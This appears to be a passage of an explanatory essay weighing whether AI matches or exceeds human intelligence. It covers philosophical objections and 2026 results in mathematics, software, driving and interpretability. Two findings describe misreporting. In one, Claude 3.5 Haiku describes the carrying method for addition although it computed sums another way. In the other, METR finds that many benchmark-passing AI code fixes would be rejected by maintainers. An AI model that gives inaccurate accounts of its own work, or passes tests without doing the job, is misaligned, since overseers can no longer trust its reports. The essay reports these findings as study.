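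The figure is also a poor measure of how hard someone is thinking. A judge who deliberates for a week and returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty produces at most one bit. Zheng and Meister's estimate supports the claim that machines can take in and give out information much faster than people, but not that they can make better judgements. A 100,000-word book holds about 500,000 bits at one bit per character. A person would take three to five hours to read it at the speeds in the table, while today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

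The slowness may even have benefits. Genewein and colleagues discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of one another because they can exchange so little information. A machine without this bottleneck might never develop such abstractions. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of ours, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

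### What digital minds can share

A digital mind is a program, and its owner can pause it, back it up, move it to better hardware or run a million copies of it. People cannot do any of this with a brain. A surgeon takes decades to become experienced and then retires, while a copy of a program starts with everything the original has learned.

Copies can also learn from one another without using language. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has been pointing this out since 2023. Suppose a thousand copies of a network start with the same parameters and each is trained on different books. The training program calculates how each copy's parameters should change, averages the thousand sets of changes and applies the result to every copy, so each learns something from the books the others were trained on. This works because a given parameter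 has the same function in every copy. No two human brains have matching connections, so people have to put what they know into words and transmit it at a few dozen bits per second.

Developers already use this method to train large models across thousands of chips. It is less useful once the models are deployed, because most agents keep their parameters fixed. Genewein and colleagues also caution that an agent may not be able to learn to make good decisions just from a recording of what another agent did. For example, someone who only watches a driver never learns what would have happened if the driver had braked later.

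### Four routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence from AGI, by which they mean roughly the median human level. Developers could follow several at once.

One way machines might surpass people is through continued scaling. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly 10 times a year. If the trend lasted another decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 10 billion, so each copy of a system running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if no single copy were cleverer than a person, millions of them working at high speed could do things that no human organisation can. But the trend may not last, since developers may run out of high-quality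 human text before 2030. More computing power also rarely solves a hard problem without a better search method.

Changing the method is another route. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining and post-training a network and then fixing its parameters will not lead to AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning. Researchers are working on several such additions. A completely new design might overcome deeper limits, but nobody can predict what it would be.

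Organisation offers a third route. Human companies need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, whereas an artificial one could talk to every employee. It is unclear how much a group gains if all its members are copies of the same model, since human teams benefit from members who know different things. The remaining route is for AI to help design its successors.

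None of these routes leads to a machine that can do everything. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligence, human or machine, including the speed of light and the time that physical experiments take. A superintelligence studying how a drug affects people over ten years might have to wait ten years for the results. However, these limits are far above the human level.

### Turing's list of objections

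In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing responded to nine objections to thinking machines. He called one of them the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. That fear may be a good reason not to build them, but it is not evidence that they can't be built. Turing suspected that the objection was especially common among intellectuals, because they value thinking most and are most inclined to base their sense of human superiority on it. He did not think the objection needed refuting, and suggested that people who felt this way needed consolation instead.

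The theological objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines. If correct, it would rule out thinking machines of every kind. Turing answered that this limits God's power, since an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. Chalmers discusses a similar secular view, that something non-physical affects what the brain does and no machine can reproduce its effects. He is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it influences behaviour in a way that nobody could copy. He regards the matter as not entirely settled.

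Other objections on Turing's list apply only to certain machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and proposed building one that learned as a child does. Developers now train neural networks to do many things that no programmer knows how to write as instructions, so Lovelace's remark does not describe these networks well.

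### What follows from Gödel's theorem

Turing also considered an objection from mathematics, which the philosopher J. R. Lucas made famous in 1961 and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically. In outline, the argument goes like this:

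1. If a mathematician's mind is a computer program, then some formal system F yields exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can prove.
2. Suppose that F is consistent, so that it never yields both a statement and its opposite.
3. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood about what it can prove. A consistent system with basic arithmetic cannot do that, so F does not prove G.
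4. But that is just what G states, so G is true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. F therefore does not capture everything the mathematician can prove.
6. The same reasoning works for any system F, so the mathematician's mind is not a computer program.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. The reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. That is easy enough when F is a short list of familiar axioms. But a system that described everything a person can prove might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it contained no contradiction.

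People are also not consistent. Mathematicians publish mistaken proofs, and Gottlob Frege built a system of arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent. Turing wrote in the 1940s, in a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), that the argument from Gödel's theorem requires the machine to make no mistakes, "but this is not a requirement for intelligence". *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects that a machine that makes random errors is still subject to the incompleteness results. That is true, but Lucas's argument requires people to be free of the limits that apply to machines, and a mathematician is in the same position as a machine that is usually right and sometimes wrong.

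The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that F's inability to establish G proves little. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This does not show that they are more intelligent than he is.

A later paper, *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018), uses Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Turing described in 1936, instead of Gödel's theorem. It concludes that at least some people cannot be both computable and sound in a certain technical sense. Anyone who thinks human reasoning is computable can accept this conclusion and give up the claim that human reasoning is sound.

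Even if the argument worked, it might not rule out all machines. Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine of any kind. Penrose, however, thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, ordinary computers cannot equal the brain, but Chalmers points out that engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes.

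### Skill without rules

Another objection on Turing's list is that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every possible situation. Drivers have a rule for a red light and a rule for a green light, but they may see both lit at once. Turing answered that people can behave according to laws of nature without following any rules they could write down.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the objection at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time were writing programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work that way. A beginner on a bicycle may think about which way to lean, but an experienced cyclist leans without thinking and could not put most of what she knows into words. She learned it through having a body that can lose its balance, and she notices what matters on a busy road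 without first listing everything in sight.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. Researchers spent decades writing common-sense knowledge as rules, and the systems remained brittle. But as Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work by processes below the level of symbols, as in a neural network. The networks behind current AI contain no list of rules for conversation or for recognising a face. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts against one way of building intelligent machines, which is to program them with explicit rules.

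His point about the body is harder to dismiss. A network trained only on text may have processed thousands of descriptions of cycling, but it has no experience of riding a bicycle. If some abilities can only come from acting in the world, a program in a data centre will lack them until somebody gives it a body or a good simulation of one. Engineers can do both, so this objection too applies to a particular method rather than to all machines.

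### Can mathematics describe a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They first made the case in a 2022 book and stand by it in the revised edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. To engineer human-level intelligence, they argue, someone would have to model the human mind and brain well enough to predict their behavior. But the brain is a complex system, and mathematics can describe complex systems only partly.

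"Complex" has a technical meaning here. A jet engine is complicated, but its parts obey equations that engineers can write down. A complex system changes its own make-up over time, never settles into equilibrium, and behaves differently depending on its context and distant past. Its past average behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do next, which undermines statistical learning from past data. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith liken the best a computer could do to a weather forecast, which imitates only some aspects of the weather. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that faster hardware would not help, because the model itself is missing. Smith told the University at Buffalo, for *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in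 mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at Buffalo, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this falls far short of proving impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no known type of mathematical model fits complex systems, but they do not prove that no other type could. They even cite a textbook on complex systems that describes such systems as algorithmic.

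Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so good. Human drivers are not perfect, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than they do. He distinguishes between emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, and simulating it, which means producing the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. AI researchers mostly want the results. Even weather forecasts support Rapaport's case, since they only partly imitate the weather but are still far better than anything a person could produce unaided.

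Evolution produced the human brain without a mathematical model of one, which suggests a further difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith. If they are right that algorithms cannot do the same, their conclusion holds for computers, but not obviously for a device that people grow or assemble from other materials.

### A proof that learning from human data is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that machine learning cannot, in a realistic amount of time, find a program that behaves like a human. They accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation and that such a program exists, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

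They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, and n is the length of its description.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is their number.
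- B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in the situation s.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- ε(n) is a small margin, which may shrink as situations get longer, but not too fast.

If there are four possible behaviours and a person would show only one of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only needs to do slightly better than that, and she does not have to succeed every time she tries.

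To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string of zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that the task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

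If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on fresh examples. The program would do better than chance if a perfect program existed, and could not if none did, so this test would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is believed to be impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia has no such method. They describe any AI system that engineers build in the near future as at best a "decoy" that cannot come close to human behaviour across the full range of situations.

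The reasoning is valid only if a method that learns from human behaviour would also work on the data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that nobody has shown this. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process that a computer can run quickly, including one that scrambles its labels with a cipher. Human behaviour has far more structure. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of the game. A method could use such structure to learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on scrambled labels.

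To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" throughout with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. Every step of the proof stays the same, but the conclusion would now be that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. The proof would equally rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

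This doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people sometimes carry out procedures as hard to learn as a cipher. But people usually need pen and paper for these, and learning might be much easier if the data included their written steps. A repaired proof would also need an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

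Even if the proof were repaired, it would only be about making machines that resemble people, and a machine does not have to resemble people to surpass them. Dr. Ingenia succeeds only if her program does what a human might do. A program would fail her test if it found a winning chess move no human would consider, or proved a theorem no human could prove.

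## Where does AI already exceed people, and where does it fall short?

By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century, and it could sometimes finish software jobs that take a professional several days, but it had also driven cars into closed roadworks.

### From a geometry puzzle to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics allows an unusually fair comparison between AI and people. Many of the best human experts have already tried and failed to solve its famous open problems, and a proof is either right or wrong.

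In May 2026 OpenAI tested a general-purpose model on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model proved him wrong. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI called this the first time that AI had solved a prominent open problem autonomously.

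AI can also solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The benchmark is Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, by the research group Epoch AI, and its problems have answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

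That month an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each. It proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Only one of the seven had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and said the work cost millions of dollars, Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

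OpenAI's next release cost much less per result. On 6 October it published manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the original list. A mathematician who solved a handful of such problems would have had a distinguished career. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, but 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

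On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. When ripples on a pond converge, they can pile up at one point. According to the conjecture, the most extreme focusing is always brief, so waves are usually much less concentrated than in the worst case. The model's proof covers every dimension and was formalized in Lean a day later, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (Zhang, 2026). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

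The most famous of these is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and the claim is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is 78,628. Under the hypothesis, the error there can be at most about 550, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

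In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that Claude did raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

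The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody has read it all. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) why they have full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matches that statement exactly. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

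### A faster way to solve 3-SAT

AI also overturned a widely held belief in computer science. In the problem 3-SAT, someone receives a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" and has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes the whole formula true. With n letters there are 2^n combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that no method escapes this kind of growth: there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

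2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

- n is the number of letters in the formula.
- C is a fixed constant.
- log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

The expression shrinks extremely slowly. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 letters, so there is no improvement over trying every combination. It falls to one half only at 2^256 letters, a number with 78 digits. The result is therefore unlikely to speed up any software soon, but it matters for theory because hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis.

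Lance Fortnow, a specialist in this field, notes other limits in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For example, the algorithm does nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. It also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. After the Riemann proof, prediction markets put the chance of an answer before 2028 above 50%, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advised against expecting one soon.

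### What the machines did alone

In most of these cases, people chose the problem and an AI system found the solution. Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes the text as mostly AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

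People had a larger role in the Riemann proof. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, proposed combining two ideas and found a promising setting for this. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. It is not known whether either could have produced the proof alone.

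Other cases are harder to judge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems, publicly questioned whether OpenAI took its approach to the Navier-Stokes equations from research by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denied this. For the 372 problems, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model had on the rest.

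Solutions to famous problems also do not show how much faster research as a whole is moving. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate, but it came out before that autumn's results. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the October proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. But OpenAI had run a new model on thousands of problems at once, so the burst could partly reflect a backlog of problems that suited the model. Distinguishing this from a lasting increase would take several more years of data.

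### Software jobs that take days

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by the length of the jobs they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- P is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the time a skilled person needs for that task.
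- h is the model's time horizon. When t = h, P is 50%.
- b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (November 2026), METR reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The tasks are largely software work. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

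A 50% success rate would be poor for an employee, but it is less of a problem for a model if the user can recognise success, because the model can try again. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. However, a model may repeat the same mistake, and many jobs have no test to identify a successful attempt.

### When nothing can check the answer

Even in programming, AI can pass a test without doing the job well. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in public software, and automated tests check the results. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) found that maintainers of such software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed. Anyone who judged the models by their benchmark scores alone would therefore have overestimated how useful they were. Models have advanced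 since then, and METR's November report found progress on tasks that are hard to score, too.

The Riemann proof has a similar weakness. Lean can check whether an argument is correct, but no program can confirm that it explains anything. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Maier points out that nobody can yet explain the proof from end to end. Mathematicians want explanations because they build on one another's ideas. People are already doing some of the work of explaining the 3-SAT result, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days.

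Forecasts can't be checked quickly either. Mowshowitz describes someone asking Claude how likely it was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It had overlooked the possibility that the person was asking because a proof already existed. Human forecasters were badly wrong too, so this is poor evidence that people have better judgement. It does show that skill at proving theorems doesn't guarantee good judgement about how soon someone will prove one.

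### Learning on the job

A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected and is better at the job a year later. Most AI agents improve much less with experience, because their parameters stay fixed and they can only keep notes. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preference for morning phone calls, but they help much less with skills that people find hard to put into words, such as sensing when a negotiation is about to fail.

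Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks, so they tend to hide models' weakness at learning from day-to-day experience. A person who has spent ten years at a company knows why it dropped a product and whom to ask about an old database. Comparing a model with skilled people who are new to a task is weak evidence of how it would compare with that person. Developers can train a new version on what earlier ones did, but that is a slow and indirect substitute for learning from a mistake made the day before.

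### Driverless cars

Machines have fewer chances to learn physical work by trial and error than they have to learn mathematics. A model can attempt thousands of proofs in the time a robot takes to fold one shirt, and a failed proof breaks nothing. Among the exceptions, driving has the longest public record, which shows that machines can become good at a physical task and still fail in odd ways.

Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week in American cities. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This is the company's own comparison, but the difference is large and the mileage is enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. The miles are still too few to compare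 death rates reliably, because American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, and even at that rate one would expect only about three.

Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from them after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Few human drivers would try to pass a police roadblock, and most who did would know they were doing something wrong.

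Human drivers cause many injuries because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and a computer avoids all of these. But roadblocks are rare and come in many forms, so a system with an excellent average safety record can still fail at one that any learner driver would understand. When a person makes such a mistake, it usually affects one car, but a fault in software that every car runs may affect the whole fleet.

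A Waymo car is also specialised. It cannot lift a passenger's suitcase into the boot or change its own tyre, and no robot has a public record in plumbing or nursing comparable to Waymo's in driving.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, before any of that autumn's results, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued that AI had already passed the human standard and that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that it is unfair to demand that a machine know everything or excel at everything, since no person does.

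They also accept that no single test is decisive. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues propose to treat machines the same way. An account by Johnson, for the university, sets out their three levels of evidence:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a test published in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
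- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few people would ever reach the third. The proofs from the following months are strong evidence that AI has reached the third level in mathematics, but they provide much less evidence about the breadth that the definition requires.

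Much of the article answers objections, and philosophers soon challenged those answers in a discussion on the website Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* One objection is that language models have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They see requiring a body as a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story pointed out that their own definition is based on what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving one's hands is not a cognitive task, but recognising that a road is closed surely is, and driverless cars still sometimes fail at tasks of that kind.

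Another objection is that a generally intelligent being sets its own goals, whereas an AI system waits for instructions. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly but never spoke first. Will Conner found this argument far too hasty and suggested that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when it meets a new situation and adapt as it pursues them. METR's results weaken the objection somewhat, since an agent must set itself many smaller goals to finish a job that takes a person 27 hours, though people still decide what the job is.

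Language models need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. This is the objection Chen and colleagues answer least convincingly. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, and the slower learner would fall behind in a job that changes every month.

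Models also produce false statements that sound confident. Chen and colleagues note that people have false memories and biases too, and that nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. One commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they know less well, while a language model's mistakes are much harder to predict. Unpredictable mistakes are a stronger reason to distrust a model than to deny that it is intelligent.

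Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends heavily on the definition. If AGI means matching an ordinary person at most tasks someone can do by reading and writing, Chen and colleagues have a strong case that it has arrived, and that case has become stronger since February. If it includes learning a job over months or handling the physical world as reliably as an adult, current systems fall short. The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the whole approach because he thinks good answers are evidence of intelligence only if the system produces them in something like the way we do.

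## Does it matter that AI does not work like a human brain?

Maudlin's objection rests on a real difference between brains and language models. An artificial neuron has little in common with a living one, although engineers took the word "neuron" from biology and both systems are networks of connected units.

### Two kinds of neuron

An artificial neuron performs one short calculation:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

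- x₁ to xₙ are the numbers that arrive from other neurons.
- w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which are among the parameters that training adjusts.
- b is an offset, which training also adjusts.
- f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone.
- y is the number that the neuron passes on.

An artificial neuron with inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and an offset of 4 calculates 1 − 3 + 4 and passes on the result, 2. Engineers based this design on what neuroscientists knew in the 1950s, according to Quanta Magazine's *How computationally complex is a single neuron* (2021).

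A neuron in the human cortex receives signals through thousands of connections called synapses, which sit on branching fibres called dendrites. A pulse that reaches a synapse releases a chemical that changes the voltage in the receiving cell. The size of the change depends on where the signal lands on the branch and which other signals have arrived in the last few milliseconds. If the voltage near the cell body gets high enough, the cell fires its own pulse, called a spike. Other chemicals, such as dopamine, alter how whole regions of the brain respond. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker while the brain is in use, so people learn as they work, whereas the parameters of most language models stay fixed during use.

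In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured how much an artificial neuron leaves out by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single cortical neuron, spike by spike. They needed a network five to eight layers deep. Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a molecule that lets nearby synapses reinforce one another. When they removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A living neuron may be more complicated than the simulation.

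Counting parameters therefore exaggerates how close a model is to a brain in size, and even by that count the brain is larger. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 150 million synapses, according to Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. At that density, half a cubic centimetre of cortex has about as many synapses as a 70-billion-parameter model has parameters.

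But the experiment with the simulated neuron also shows that enough simple units together can reproduce the behaviour of a complicated one. What the units are made of does not determine what method the whole network uses, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic described how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers without writing anything down. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 9", and worked out which features activate which others. Their account on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for this research, shows two processes running side by side when the model adds 36 and 59:

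- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

Children learn a different method at school. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method, although they had found no sign that it had carried the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it.

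The method partly resembles how people add. People also know 6 + 9 by heart, and many of them check a sum by estimating it. People, too, are often wrong about how their own minds work. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people regularly give mistaken reasons for their choices. But people who say they carried the 1 when adding are usually right.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside sums, for example when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what they think it does, because the last digit changed to match 9 + 9.

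Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that its researchers don't understand most of what their models do. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far less capable than the models of late 2026. The example shows that a model can get the right answer by a method nobody taught it, and that asking the model is a poor way to find out what the method was.

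### Do models and brains represent things alike?

Researchers can compare the way a model adds with the standard human method, but nobody can write down how people follow a story. For stories, researchers therefore compare activity in the brain with activity in the model.

Hong, Wang and colleagues recorded signals from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They gave the transcript to language models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts the brain's response to each word from the numbers inside the model. They then tested the formula on a part of the podcast they had held back. Larger models gave better predictions, although the improvement levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

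A similar pattern appears with images. The 2025 paper *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* found that early layers of the image model DINOv3 best predict activity in the brain areas that handle simple visual detail, while later layers best predict activity in higher areas, though the correlation was a modest 0.38.

However, a model can predict brain activity for reasons unrelated to how the brain processes language. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three datasets behind an influential claim that language models process language much as brains do. The earlier researchers had divided sentences at random between fitting and testing, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could end up in both sets. Brain activity drifts slowly, so it is similar for neighbouring sentences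 whatever they mean. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that used only which sentences were close together, with no information about language. It predicted brain activity about as well as the language model GPT-2 XL did. In one dataset it accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained, and in another for nearly all of it.

When Hadidi and colleagues held back whole passages instead, the baseline became useless, but GPT-2 XL still had some predictive power. Hong, Wang and colleagues had also held back continuous stretches of the podcast, so their result avoids this flaw. Some of the resemblance is therefore real, but it is weaker than the most cited work implied.

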